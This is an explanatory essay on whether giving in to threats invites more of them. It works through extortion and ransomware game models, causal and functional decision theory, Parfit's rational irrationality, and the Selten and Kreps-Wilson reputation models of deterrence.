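# Whether giving in to threats and pressure invites more of them: acts, policies and precommitment

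## How a threat works, and why the response matters before it is made

A person, firm or state under threat can often limit the damage by giving in. But a readiness to give in may be why someone made the threat, and a payment that ends one threat may invite another. Economists and strategists have studied this trade-off since the 1950s, first in wage bargaining and nuclear deterrence and later in kidnapping, hijacking and ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). Decision theorists, who study what makes a choice rational, use the same cases to test their theories. Similar reasoning appears in arguments about races, especially the race to build advanced AI, where the pressure comes from a competitor's pace, even if nobody has demanded anything.

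A threat, in the strict sense, is a declared intention to harm someone unless they comply, made only to gain compliance, where carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off. A concession is doing all or part of what the threatener demands. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) distinguished such threats from announcements of what one would do anyway. A firm that warns it will cut its price if a competitor does is only describing its own incentives. A driver who threatens to ram any car that does not give way has no reason to do so either before or after the other driver refuses. Some real cases are hard to classify as threats, warnings or offers, but the clear ones are enough to show how threats work.

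### One extortion game

In a simple game, a threatener demands D = 10 from a target and threatens harm of H = 50 if the target refuses. Making the threat costs the threatener c = 1, and carrying it out costs a further e = 5. The threatener first decides whether to threaten. If it does, the target either meets the demand or refuses. After a refusal, the threatener either inflicts the harm or lets the matter drop.

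| Course of play | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat; target pays | +9 | −10 |
| Threat; target refuses; threatener inflicts the harm | −6 | −50 |
| Threat; target refuses; threatener lets it drop | −1 | 0 |

A target who already faces a credible threat, meaning one that others have reason to expect the threatener will carry out, does better to pay if paying costs 10 and refusing costs 50. The target need not be certain that the harm will follow. If the target puts the chance of the harm at q, refusing costs 50q on average, so paying is better whenever q exceeds 0.2.

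The threatener's difficulty is in the last two rows. Once the target has refused, the threatener ends up at −6 if he inflicts the harm and at −1 if he drops the threat. The demand has already failed, so he gains nothing by inflicting the harm. A target who is sure that the threatener will reason this way refuses and loses nothing, and a threatener who foresees the refusal makes no threat and avoids losing 1.

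Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright (2019), in *To pay or not*, reached the same result in a richer model. They adapted the economist Reinhard Selten's kidnapping game to ransomware. The victim may answer the demand with a lower offer, but the further the offer falls short, the greater the chance that the criminal destroys the files out of irrational aggression. If *a* is that chance when the victim offers nothing, and *W* is the victim's loss if the files are destroyed, the most profitable demand for a criminal who runs no risk of capture is *W* × *a*/(1 + *a*). When *a* is zero, the ransom is also zero. The victim knows that a criminal who is certain to stay calm will take any positive offer over none, so the attack is not worth the trouble. When *W* is 50 and *a* is 0.25, the demand is 50 × 0.25/1.25 = 10, coincidentally the same as in the simple game. The demand depends on the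 chance of destruction the victim perceives, whatever the criminal privately intends.

Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a reprinted lecture from 1959, treated this weakness as inherent in threats and listed four ways round it. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that he loses by backing down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational (Ellsberg gave Hitler as an example of someone who did not need to pretend). All four change the target's estimate of q. They also explain the oddity, pointed out by Schelling, that the more certain the punishment for refusal is, the less often anyone has to inflict it, because the target gives in.

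For a threat to work, the victim must also expect something in return for paying. In the simple game, payment ends the matter, but a ransomware criminal can keep the money and still withhold the files. Cartwright and colleagues show that this freedom does not help the criminal, because a victim who expects to be cheated will not pay. Criminals who attack many victims therefore benefit from a reputation for being harsh with those who refuse and reliable with those who pay. Some strains of ransomware, including CryptoWall, did gain a reputation for returning files.

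### When a threat is worth making

Suppose that the threatener has solved the problem of credibility and always carries out a threat that the target refuses. Let p be the probability that the target pays. The threat costs 1 for certain, brings in 10 with probability p, and costs a further 5 with probability 1 − p. The threatener gains on average when

pD − (1 − p)e − c > 0, which rearranges to p > (c + e)/(D + e) = 6/15 = 0.4.

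A target known to pay less than four times in ten is therefore not worth threatening.

The harm H does not appear in this formula. It determines whether a threatened target pays, while the demand and the threatener's own costs determine whether anyone gains by threatening the target. Schelling observed that a threat cannot be too large to deter unless its size makes it hard to believe. Raising H from 50 to 500 would make payment more tempting but would not benefit a threatener whose target still refused.

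If a threatener would never carry out the threat and the target knows it, p is zero and he loses 1 by making it. If targets wrongly believe he would, he still risks only that 1, and he gains once more than one target in ten pays. A threatener who punishes just over one refusal in five gives targets enough reason to pay and needs a payment rate of only about 0.18. The threshold of 0.4 therefore applies to a threatener who always punishes, and it falls as he punishes less often, as long as targets still believe him.

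A target known to pay with a probability just under 0.4 attracts no threats and loses nothing. Just above 0.4, threats arrive, and the target pays 10 in about four cases out of ten and suffers a harm of 50 in the other six, an average loss of about 34. The loss then shrinks as the target becomes more compliant, down to 10 for one who always pays. Moderately firm targets therefore do worst, because they comply often enough to attract threats but still refuse often enough to suffer much of the harm.

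These calculations correspond to two ways of reasoning. Act-level reasoning means choosing the act with the best consequences, taking the present situation as given. A target who reasons this way when facing a credible threat compares a loss of 10 from paying with a loss of 50 from refusing, and pays. Policy-level reasoning means choosing the general rule of response with the best results, including its effect on which situations arise. Here the target compares a rule of paying, which attracts the threat and loses 10, with a rule of refusing, which attracts no threat and loses nothing. Both comparisons use the same numbers, but only the first treats the existence of the threat as fixed.

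*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a case in which the best act once a threat has been made conflicts with the best policy to have beforehand. An artificial agent has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher who can predict the agent perfectly from its source code has written a virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day, and only a payment of $100 million from the agent will stop it. The researcher dislikes risk and releases the virus only when sure of payment. An agent that starts its reasoning from the moment of release pays, because $100 million is less than $150 million. The researcher foresees this, so he releases the virus and collects the money. If the agent would refuse to pay, the researcher foresees that too and does not release the virus.

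Soares and Fallenstein treat a policy as a map from observations to actions. The agent first finds the best map for the whole problem, then looks up what to do when it sees that the virus is loose. They note that a designer who reasons about individual acts would still want to build an agent that refuses. Reasoning about acts and reasoning about policies recommend the same thing before the threat arrives and differ only afterward.

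The payment rate that makes a threat worthwhile varies widely between the standard examples. In Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice threatens to press a button that would destroy all $10,000 of Bob's money, at a cost of $500 to herself, unless he sends her $1,000. Baumann then gives Bob a button that would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If Bob is certain to press it in response, Alice's cost of carrying out her threat rises to $2,500. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a blackmailer who wants $1,000 and whose only means of harming her victim would cost them $1,000,000 each. If making the threat costs nothing, the formula gives the following thresholds for these cases.

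| Example | Demand | Harm to target | Cost of carrying out | Threat gains if payment rate exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple game (c = 1) | 10 | 50 | 5 | 0.40 |
| Baumann, Alice's button only | $1,000 | $10,000 | $500 | 0.33 |
| Baumann, Bob certain to retaliate | $1,000 | $11,000 | $2,500 | 0.71 |
| Soares and Fallenstein | $100 million | $150 million | $150 million | 0.60 |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.999 |

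The blackmailer in the last row needs near certainty, so the example makes her an excellent predictor. Alice's threat is worth making even if she is wrong about Bob most of the time. A companion essay, *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, similarly argues that extortion works well only where the threatener's possible gain is large relative to his possible loss.

The case for a rule of refusal depends on threateners having some idea of the target's rule and responding to it. Real threateners misjudge people, and some don't try to find out what a target's rule is. Suppose that every refused threat ends in harm, so that a target loses 50 each time it refuses and 10 each time it pays. Refusal is then the better rule only if it cuts the number of threats by more than four fifths. If it only halved the number, the target would lose two and a half times as much as it would by paying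 every time. How strongly threateners respond to what they know of their targets is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a kidnapping gang and a foreign ministry.

Schelling held that a target should show obstinacy before the threatener commits himself, and that being out of town when the messenger arrives does no good if the threat is already fixed. Beforehand, a prospective target can do what a threat would forbid, share the risk with others, or become hard to reach. Schelling also suggested, as a perhaps impractical idea, a law immediately confining a kidnap victim's friends and relatives, so that kidnappers would have nobody to bargain with. If the target's obstinacy fails to convince and the threatener commits himself anyway, both sides lose.

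### Four routes from a concession to further threats

People who say that giving in invites more threats may have any of four mechanisms in mind. The simplest is that the same threatener learns. In Schelling's account, a concession moves one party towards the other's position and also changes the opponent's estimate of that party's firmness. It may also expose an earlier show of resolve as a fraud, so that the opponent discounts the next one. How much the opponent learns depends on how he reads the concession. A family that sells its house to meet a ransom, for example, shows that it would pay once but not that it could pay again. Schelling therefore advised anyone who must concede to find an excuse, preferably a reinterpretation of the original stand that the opponent will accept.

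Other potential threateners may also learn from a concession. A union that bargains with many employers can argue, with some justification, that backing down at one plant would hurt it at the others. Secrecy can prevent this, but less reliably than a victim might hope, because ransomware criminals may hold data on what past victims were willing to pay, as Cartwright and colleagues point out. Baumann thinks the strongest signalling effect on the target's side is that other extortionists are encouraged. Giving in to a demand for $10,000 may therefore cost well over $10,000 once later demands are counted.

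Part of that extra cost falls on others. *“Extortionality” in Ransomware Attacks*, a paper in *Information Systems Research*, presents a model that starts from the observation that firms which pay raise the chance of a future breach for themselves and for other firms. The title combines extortion with externality, the economists' word for a cost that one party's choice imposes on others. A firm that looks only to its own losses will count the added risk to itself but not the risk to other firms, and so may pay when firms as a group would be better off if it refused. This conflict of interest between victims would exist even if every firm agreed on how to reason about threats.

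A third way that paying can lead to more threats is by funding them. If each threat costs 1 to make, a payment of 10 covers ten more. This doesn't depend on anyone learning from the payment. Even if the target pays in secret and the threatener believes this target will never pay again, he can use the money to hire help, buy tools and look for other targets. The effect is larger if a lack of money was holding him back. A gang that already has more money than it can use gets richer from a ransom but can't make more threats than before.

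Paying causes all three of these mechanisms, so act-level reasoning can take them into account, and a target who uses it does not have to be short-sighted. In the simple game, paying saves 40 now. If each further threat costs the target another 10, refusing becomes the better act if paying would bring on more than four extra threats. A target who expects five should therefore refuse on act-level grounds alone.

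The remaining possibility is that the threatener foresaw the concession and made the threat for that reason. Yudkowsky and Soares isolate this possibility in a problem they call mechanical blackmail, shown in the last row of the table above. The blackmailer holds information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it, and once the program is running, only a payment of $1,000 within 24 hours can stop it. She predicts the victim perfectly and starts the program only if she foresees payment. The victim then receives a blackmail letter.

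The blackmail has already happened by the time the victim chooses, so her choice cannot affect whether she is blackmailed. If she considers only the consequences of her act, she sees a choice between losing $1,000 and losing $1,000,000, and pays. But she would not have received the letter if she were someone who refuses to pay. Her response and the threat are linked because the blackmailer's forecast and her choice both depend on the way she makes decisions, even though her response does not cause the threat.

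A test case separates this route from the others. Suppose the target pays in secret, and the threatener destroys the money and never threatens anyone again. Nobody else has learned that the target pays, and the payment has funded nothing. Act-level reasoning then gives no reason to refuse, but policy-level reasoning still does, because the target's rule of paying is what prompted the threat. Anyone who still thinks the target should have refused is relying on prediction, while anyone who thinks paying was plainly right must have objected to paying in other cases because of its ordinary consequences.

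The simple game suggests that much of the fourth route may survive without perfect prediction, because the threatener only needs to know whether the chance of payment is above or below 0.4. A ransomware criminal with access to a company's files can learn a lot about what the data are worth to it. But much everyday prediction relies on past conduct, and in those cases the routes overlap, because the threatener learns what to expect from one concession and exploits that in the next threat. A record showing that those who pay receive more threats would fit all four routes equally well. The remedies differ, though. Secrecy helps against an audience and confiscation helps against funding, but a target facing a good predictor has to be, or become, someone who would refuse.

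*Research priorities for preventing threats* argues that a threatener who can predict perfectly either foresees that the target will give in, and so has no need to carry out the threat, or foresees refusal and does not make it. A reader comments that the threatener could instead choose not to predict the target's response and commit to threatening regardless.

### The main answers

The main views differ on which of these routes should count and what a target can do about them. Under causal decision theory (CDT), you should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. A target following CDT judges each response to a threat by its own consequences, including anything threateners would learn from a payment or fund with it, but ignores the fact that the threatener foresaw the payment. Those who stress reputation, meaning what others infer about your future conduct from your past conduct,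 keep the same standard and argue that it often favours refusal when there are enough onlookers. Advocates of precommitment think the target should act in advance to remove the option of paying or attach a penalty to it. Defenders of resolute choice think no such device is necessary, and that a person can carry out a plan simply because it was the best one to adopt.

In functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT), the fact that others can predict your choice affects what you should choose. Under FDT, you choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. UDT has you follow the policy that looked best before you learned which situation you are in. Under both theories, the victim of mechanical blackmail should refuse even after the letter arrives. Critics answer that threateners can have policies too. A threatener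 known to punish every refusal, whatever the target's rule, puts the same pressure on the target that a target with a firm rule of refusal puts on the threatener. The argument so far doesn't determine which of them gives way.

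## Judging each threat by its own consequences

The act-level case for giving in rests on the fact that the threatener has already made the threat by the time the target must answer it, and refusing cannot undo that. In the simple game, a target who refuses a credible threat loses 50 instead of 10, and should be able to say what benefit justifies losing the extra 40. That benefit could be fewer threats next year or the safety of the next victim, but it cannot be avoiding a threat that has already been made.

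### What counts as a consequence

Causal decision theory turns this into a procedure. You list the possible states of the world that your act cannot influence, where each state also fixes what would follow from each act open to you. You then weigh the results of an act by how likely you think each state is. In a formula from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the expected utility of an act A is

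EU(A) = Σ P(Kᵢ) × U(Kᵢ & A),

where P(Kᵢ) is the probability of state Kᵢ and U(Kᵢ & A) is the value of doing A in that state. The target in the simple game faces two such states. In one, which has probability q, the threatener will punish a refusal. In the other he will let the matter drop. Weighing the two gives the earlier threshold of q = 0.2, above which paying is better.

The target's choice does not change the probabilities of these states, even when it is evidence about them. The encyclopedia gives the example of two prisoners who think exactly alike and cannot communicate. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. If one stays loyal, he can infer that his twin has too, but his loyalty did not cause his twin's, and under CDT only effects count. Similarly, someone who refuses a blackmailer learns the good news that she is the sort of person blackmailers tend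 to avoid, but this does not remove the threat she already faces.

A target can also treat too much as fixed. The encyclopedia describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, and so doesn't study. He overlooks that studying affects whether he passes. A target makes the same mistake if he pays because he reasons that later blackmailers will either come or not. If paying makes them more likely to come, the losses they cause count against paying under CDT.

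This cost can easily exceed what paying saves. The earlier figure of more than four extra threats assumed that refusal is always punished. If q is 0.5, refusing costs 25 on average and paying saves 15, so two extra threats are enough to make paying the worse choice.

The answer also depends on whose losses the target cares about. A family whose daughter is being held may count only her life and their savings, while a foreign ministry also has to count the travellers who might be kidnapped next. The family may therefore pay and the ministry may refuse, even though they agree on the facts and both judge the act of paying by its consequences.

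### Selten's twenty markets

In 1978 Selten published a game in which the intuitive argument for refusing early demands fails, even though the target faces a long series of later threateners who could learn from the refusal. A chain store has branches in 20 towns. One local competitor in each town decides, in turn, whether to enter the market, having seen what happened in the earlier towns. If it enters, the chain either accommodates it or fights a ruinous price war.

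| Course of play in one town | Chain | Competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor stays out | 5 | 1 |
| Competitor enters; chain accommodates | 2 | 2 |
| Competitor enters; chain fights | 0 | 0 |

The chain is much like a target facing twenty demands in a row, although its competitors don't threaten anyone. Accommodating a competitor is like conceding, and fighting one is like a costly refusal that might deter the next challenger.

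Backward induction means solving a game from its last decision back to its first. If the twentieth competitor enters, the chain gets 2 by accommodating and 0 by fighting. It has no later market to protect, so it accommodates. The competitor foresees this and enters, because 2 is better than the 1 it would get by staying out. In the nineteenth town, the only reason to fight would be to deter the twentieth competitor, who will enter anyway. The chain therefore accommodates there too, and the nineteenth competitor enters. The same argument applies to the eighteenth town, and so on back to the first. All twenty competitors enter, and the chain earns 40 instead of the 100 it would have earned by keeping them all out.

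A plan to fight every entrant is stable in one sense. If competitors expect a fight, each prefers to stay out, and if they all stay out, the plan costs the chain nothing. Neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* gives this pair as an example of an equilibrium that fails a stricter test, subgame perfection. According to Econlib, Selten introduced that test in 1965. It requires a strategy to be a best response at every point the game could reach, including points the strategy is meant to prevent. The plan fails because a chain that actually faced an entrant would do better to accommodate it.

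In the simple extortion game, the test rules out empty threats, so act-level reasoning does not always recommend giving in. But if the threatener has bound himself to punish refusal, it also rules out a plan to refuse, because a target who actually received the threat would do better to pay.

Selten accepted the logic of the induction but said he would not follow it. In the chain's place he would fight early entrants to deter later ones, and he had the impression that most people would do the same. In his experience, mathematically trained people granted that the argument was valid but refused to be guided by it. The higher earnings possible from deterrence help to explain why. A chain that fights anyone who enters the first 17 markets and accommodates entrants in the last three earns 17 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 91 if nobody enters before the last three. Even if it has to fight ten competitors before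 the rest are deterred, it earns 41, slightly more than the induction gives.

Trockel (1986) observed that the formal analysis of Selten's game does not support the deterrence that Selten found plausible. Selten attributed the discrepancy to limited rationality. He proposed that people make decisions at several levels, some more reasoned than others, so someone can see the rational solution and still not act on it.

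Rosenthal offered another diagnosis, which keeps act-level reasoning but drops the assumption that everyone is sure how everyone else will behave. He argued that players should treat such a game as an ordinary decision under uncertainty, putting a probability on each later choice by the others and then working backward. Suppose the chain will accommodate anyone who enters later, fighting now costs it 2, and each later competitor it deters by fighting is worth 3. Fighting is then the better act if it deters more than two thirds of a competitor on average. In the first town, with 19 competitors still to come, fighting has to lower each one's chance of entering by about 3.5 percentage points. In the nineteenth town, with one to come, it has to lower that competitor's chance by about 67 points.

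So a chain that judges each act by its consequences can have good reason to fight early and give in late. The induction rules this out only if the competitors are certain to enter regardless, and real competitors are rarely so certain of what a chain will do. (The economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson later showed that even a slight doubt about the chain's motives can be enough.)

### When paying is the better act

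Let F be the expected loss from everything that paying would cause and refusing would not, apart from the payment itself. It includes later threats to the target and harm to anyone else the target cares about. If payment ends the present threat, act-level reasoning favours paying whenever D + F is less than qH. In the simple game with certain punishment, that requires F to be below 40.

F is smallest in encounters that are one-off, secret or final, but none of these conditions guarantees that it is zero. A one-off blackmailer can tell others, a secret payment can still fund the next attempt, and a firm that pays just before it closes may encourage threats against firms that stay open. The case for paying is complete when the threatener cannot use what he gains and nobody else finds out, or when the target cares about none of the people who would suffer as a result.

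In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes an extreme case in which a victim can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and is certain never to face anything similar again. On the act-level view, the victim should pay whether the blackmailer chose them at random or foresaw the payment. Most people probably agree that the victim should pay. It is less clear whether they would still agree if the price were half the victim's savings, but the same reasoning applies as long as ruin would be worse.

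### Parfit on rational irrationality

If giving in is the rational response to a credible threat, it may be useful to be unable to respond rationally. Derek Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001) discusses a case that he named after Schelling. A robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man unlocks his safe. Ignoring the threat would be irrational, but giving in is also dangerous, because the robber may kill the whole family to avoid being caught. The man has a drug that will make him very irrational for a short time. Once he takes it, threatening him is pointless, and the robber has less reason to kill anyone because the man is in no state to call the police.

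Parfit held that it is rational for the man to take the drug, but that his acts under its influence are irrational. He beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. The philosopher David Gauthier objected that such acts are useful because they convince the robber that threats won't work on the man. Parfit then changed the example so that the robber sees the man take the drug and already knows what it does. The acts now convince the robber of nothing new and do only harm, so they are irrational even though the state of mind that causes them is still worth having.

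Gauthier argued that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is in the agent's interest. To challenge this, Parfit imagined two people on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. One always carries out his threats and has a bomb, which he plans to use to enslave the other. She protects herself by becoming someone who always ignores threats. This works until the bomber, in a momentary lapse, threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut. Parfit thought it had been rational for her to become disposed to ignore threats, but that it would now be irrational to die for a coconut.

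Gauthier replied that nobody need stick to a disposition that has turned out badly. Parfit answered by supposing that the disposition had earlier saved the threatened woman's life, so that acquiring it had been worthwhile on the whole. He argued that it would still be absurd for her to let it kill her now, especially if a rescue party had just landed on the beach. If Gauthier instead required the disposition to be beneficial at the moment of acting, he would escape the example but lose his conclusion, because being known to ignore threats is no longer useful once a threat has been made.

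The example is persuasive partly because the bomber has made a mistake. He threatens someone he had every reason to leave alone, so her policy has already failed by the time she has to choose. A defender of the policy can say that such failures are worth accepting if they are rare. Parfit can agree, since he thinks she was right to adopt the policy, but he rejects the inference from "it was rational to become someone who would refuse" to "it is rational to refuse". He cites an argument by the philosopher Shelly Kagan about the self-interest theory, on which an act is rational if it is likely to be best for the agent. Even if this theory gave us reason to believe a rival theory, that would not show the rival to be true, because the rival is false if the self-interest theory is true, and the support is worthless if the self-interest theory is false.

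In discussing nuclear deterrence, Gauthier thought that people who believed retaliation irrational could not form the intention to retaliate. If he was right, a target who accepts Parfit's view may find it hard to convince others that they will refuse to give in. Parfit allowed that it might then be in our interest to hold a false belief about rationality, but noted that it is hard to acquire a belief merely because it is useful, and that doing so might take something like hypnosis.

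### Why those who pay attract more threats

The most serious difficulty for the act-level view is that anyone who knows you follow it has more reason to threaten you. Suppose that each year twelve people could each make one credible threat against you, in secret. If they know you will pay, all twelve threaten you and you lose 10 each time, or 120 in total. If they know you will refuse, eleven leave you alone, but one misjudges you and threatens you anyway, and you lose 50. Refusing leaves you better off over the year, although you lose 40 more than you needed to when you refuse that one threat.

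Philosophers have argued over the same pattern in Newcomb's problem. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both it and an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if he predicted that the agent would take it alone, and nothing if he predicted that the agent would take both. Taking both yields $1,000 more whatever the closed box contains, and CDT favours it. Yet people who take only the closed box usually leave with $1 million, and they cite this as an argument against taking both.

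The philosopher David Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), replied that those who take both boxes never had a million to choose, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". The predictor had already filled the box for people he expected to choose badly. The corresponding reply about threats is that comparing a payer with a refuser is unfair, since the payer has received a threat and the refuser usually has not. If both receive the same credible threat, the payer does better.

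Lewis asked whether his opponents would have to admit that a predictor could enrich irrational people on any account of rationality, including theirs. His opponents judge an act by how good the news would be that one had done it. Lewis imagined a predictor who leaves a million only for the choice that is irrational by that standard. But once the predictor has convincingly announced the reward, news of making that choice would be excellent, so the choice becomes rational by their standard. The case contradicts itself, and Lewis concluded that the dispute was a standoff. *Richness and rationality*, a later defence of the same verdict, also holds that the argument from riches does not settle whether CDT is adequate.

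Threats differ from Newcomb's problem in a way that supports judging each threat by its own consequences. In Newcomb's problem, the agent doesn't know what is in the closed box, so taking only that box is still good news about its contents. A target who has received a threat already knows that it was made, so even someone who judges acts by their news value will usually give in, because giving in is better news than being about to suffer the harm. To justify refusing a one-off, secret threat, a critic has to go beyond news value and evaluate the choice as if the target did not yet know about the threat.

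Defenders of CDT can also admit that a person who pays has made a mistake, but say that the mistake came before the decision to pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry makes this argument about Newcomb's problem. It may be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, and someone who takes both may have prepared badly, but taking both is still rational in the circumstances. Someone who expects threats likewise has a causal reason to become a refuser, or to seem like one. Parfit pointed out that seeming like one has fewer drawbacks for anyone who can deceive others well enough.

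Schwarz suggests a change of motive instead. A target with enough pride would rather suffer the harm than submit, so refusing is the best act given what she wants. In the simple game, she would have to value the satisfaction of refusing at more than 40. Under CDT, which takes people's desires as given, her refusal would be rational. On a self-interested standard like the one Parfit discusses, it would be rational only if indulging her pride made her life go better.

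These remedies work only if the target adopts them before the threatener decides. If a blackmailer studied his victim and made up his mind last year, a change in her character today won't deter him, so under CDT he gives her no reason to change. She might still change to deter blackmailers who haven't yet studied her, if the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. But she should pay the current blackmailer unless refusing him would itself deter enough future ones.

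## Refusing because others are watching

Refusing one demand to deter later ones can be the best act, but Selten's backward induction seemed to rule this out for any series of encounters with a known end. In 1982, two pairs of economists built models that avoid this conclusion. The defenders in these models always choose whatever is best from that point on, but they still fight early challengers because the challengers are not quite sure what kind of defender they face.

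### A one per cent doubt

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) keeps Selten's series of markets and adds a second kind of defender. An ordinary defender loses by fighting an entrant, but a tough one would rather fight than share the market, perhaps because its costs are unusual or its owner enjoys fighting. The defender knows which kind it is, while the entrants know only the probability that it is tough and what happened in the earlier markets.

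| Course of play in one market | Entrant | Ordinary defender | Tough defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0 | a | a |
| Entrant enters; defender gives way | b | 0 | −1 |
| Entrant enters; defender fights | b − 1 | −1 | 0 |

Here b, the entrant's gain from an unresisted entry, lies between 0 and 1. The defender loses 1 by fighting and gains a, which is greater than 1, by keeping one entrant out. Selten's payoffs fit this pattern after rescaling, with a = 1.5 and b = 0.5.

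An entrant gains on average only if the probability of a fight is below b. In the last market only a tough defender fights, so the last entrant stays out when p, the probability that the defender is tough, is greater than b.

With two markets left, an ordinary defender has a reason to fight, because the last entrant is watching. Suppose p is below b. If ordinary defenders always fought, a fight would tell the last entrant nothing and it would enter anyway. If they never fought, a fight would prove toughness, and every ordinary defender would want to fake it. In equilibrium they fight just often enough that an entrant who has seen a fight raises its estimate to exactly b. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, this requires the overall chance of a fight, from either kind of defender, to be p/b. The entrant with two markets left therefore stays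 out when p/b is greater than b, or p > b². Repeating the step for earlier markets gives the general condition. With n markets left, counting its own, an entrant stays out when

p > bⁿ.

If b is 0.5 and the entrants think there is a 1 per cent chance that the defender is tough, the condition holds with seven markets left, since 0.5⁷ is 0.0078, but fails with six, since 0.5⁶ is 0.0156. So nobody enters until the last six markets. The table shows what happens if all the remaining entrants then enter and the defender fights each one.

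| Markets left | bⁿ | Probability of toughness | Chance of a fight | Entrant's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 0.0039 or less | 0.01 | 1 | Stay out |
| 7 | 0.0078 | 0.01 | 0.64 | Stay out |
| 6 | 0.0156 | 0.01 | 0.32 | Enter |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.5 | Either |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.5 | Either |

The probability keeps doubling with each fight until it reaches a half in the last market. An entrant that is indifferent between entering and staying out stays out with probability 1/a, or two-thirds with Selten's payoffs. This is just enough to make up for what an ordinary defender lost by fighting in the previous market. If the defender gives way even once, everyone knows that it is ordinary, and all the remaining entrants enter.

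In Selten's twenty towns, an ordinary chain under a 1 per cent doubt earns 5 in each of the first fourteen and expects an average of 2 in each of the last six. That makes 82 in all, against 40 without the doubt. If a competitor enters the first town by mistake, fighting is the better act. It costs the chain 2, while giving way would cost it 39, because thirteen later competitors who would otherwise have stayed out would enter, at a cost of 3 each.

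The result therefore answers Selten's puzzle. This plan passes the test of subgame perfection, which the old plan to fight everyone failed. Kreps and Wilson use an extension of that test, called sequential equilibrium, for games in which some players lack information. It requires each player to choose the best response at every point, given their beliefs, and to revise those beliefs by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.

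With eight or more markets left, both tough and ordinary defenders would fight, so a fight leaves the probability that the defender is tough at 1 per cent, while a single concession reduces it to zero. An ordinary defender therefore fights early on to avoid revealing that it is ordinary.

Shrinking the doubt makes surprisingly little difference in a series of a hundred markets. With b still at 0.5, a 10 per cent chance of toughness protects all but the last three markets, and a one-in-a-thousand chance protects all but the last nine.

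### The same result by another route

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached the same conclusion by assuming that entrants have a different doubt. Their established firm always loses by fighting in a single market, though only the firm knows how much. The entrants are unsure whether it calculates what is in its interest. They see a small chance that it follows a fixed rule of fighting everyone, and another small chance that its rule is to share the market with everyone. They could have ordinary reasons for this doubt, since the firm might have committed itself beforehand, be playing a larger game that they can't see, or make its decisions by committee.

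They also put an upper limit on the number of fights a determined defender would face. Suppose that staying out gets every potential entrant at least three quarters of the way from the payoff of a fought entry to the payoff of an unresisted one. If the odds that the firm is an automatic fighter are one to a thousand, at most four entrants will try it, however many markets there are. If the odds are one to a million, at most nine will. In this model too, a defender is more willing to fight when more markets remain and when it cares more about the future, and Milgrom and Roberts expected this to be true of reputations generally.

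The chance that the firm always shares has a smaller effect. It encourages some entrant to test the firm early, because until someone enters, nobody can rule out that the firm will give way.

Both results depend on which doubts the modeller allows. In one variant that Kreps and Wilson rejected, the entrants read a fight as a sign of weakness, so even a tough defender gives way. They excluded it by assuming that a fight never lowers the entrants' estimate of toughness, which is reasonable but is an extra assumption. They also suspected that a clever enough choice of the small uncertainty could produce almost any behaviour in such a game, and they thought that game theory would not help anyone decide which uncertainty to assume. The models therefore show that a concern for reputation can make refusal rational, but whether it does in a given case depends on what threateners actually suspect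 about their target.

### What refusal needs in order to pay

A target of threats is in the defender's position if enough later threateners can see how it responds, they are unsure what type of target it is, and its response is evidence of its type. The tough type might be a person too proud to pay, or a government that would fall if it paid.

Secrecy removes the first condition. If nobody can see whether a target paid, an ordinary target gains nothing by refusing and will pay. Threateners can work this out, so they hold back only if p exceeds b, as in the last market, and a 1 per cent doubt no longer protects anyone. Secrecy therefore suits a victim who has already been threatened better than one who expects threats in future, because the ability to pay quietly removes the incentive to refuse that was keeping threateners away. Hiding the payment from everyone else doesn't help if the same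 threatener comes back, because he knows about it. In Kreps and Wilson's game, it makes no difference whether one entrant tries N times or N entrants try once each, as long as the defender knows the entrants' payoffs.

A defender has no reputation to protect when the threatener will not return and nobody else is watching, as with Schwarz's victim of the $1 blackmail. This case corresponds to Kreps and Wilson's model with only one market. When there are more markets, the defender has to care enough about the later ones to resist. An ordinary defender in the model gives way to the first entrant if it values each market at less than 1/(1 + a) of the one before, a fraction that equals 0.4 with Selten's payoffs.

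The simple extortion game is harder on the target. A target who refuses a threatener who always punishes loses 40 more than one who pays, while each threat avoided saves only 10, so a is 0.25 and deterring one threat does not make up for one refusal. Kreps and Wilson say that deterrence still works in such cases when enough encounters remain, but the play towards the end is more complicated and the condition p > bⁿ no longer describes it. Even if a single refusal ended all threats in an endless series, refusing would be worthwhile only for a target who gave each later threat more than 80 per cent of the weight of the one before. A multinational company or a foreign ministry might do so, but most families would not.

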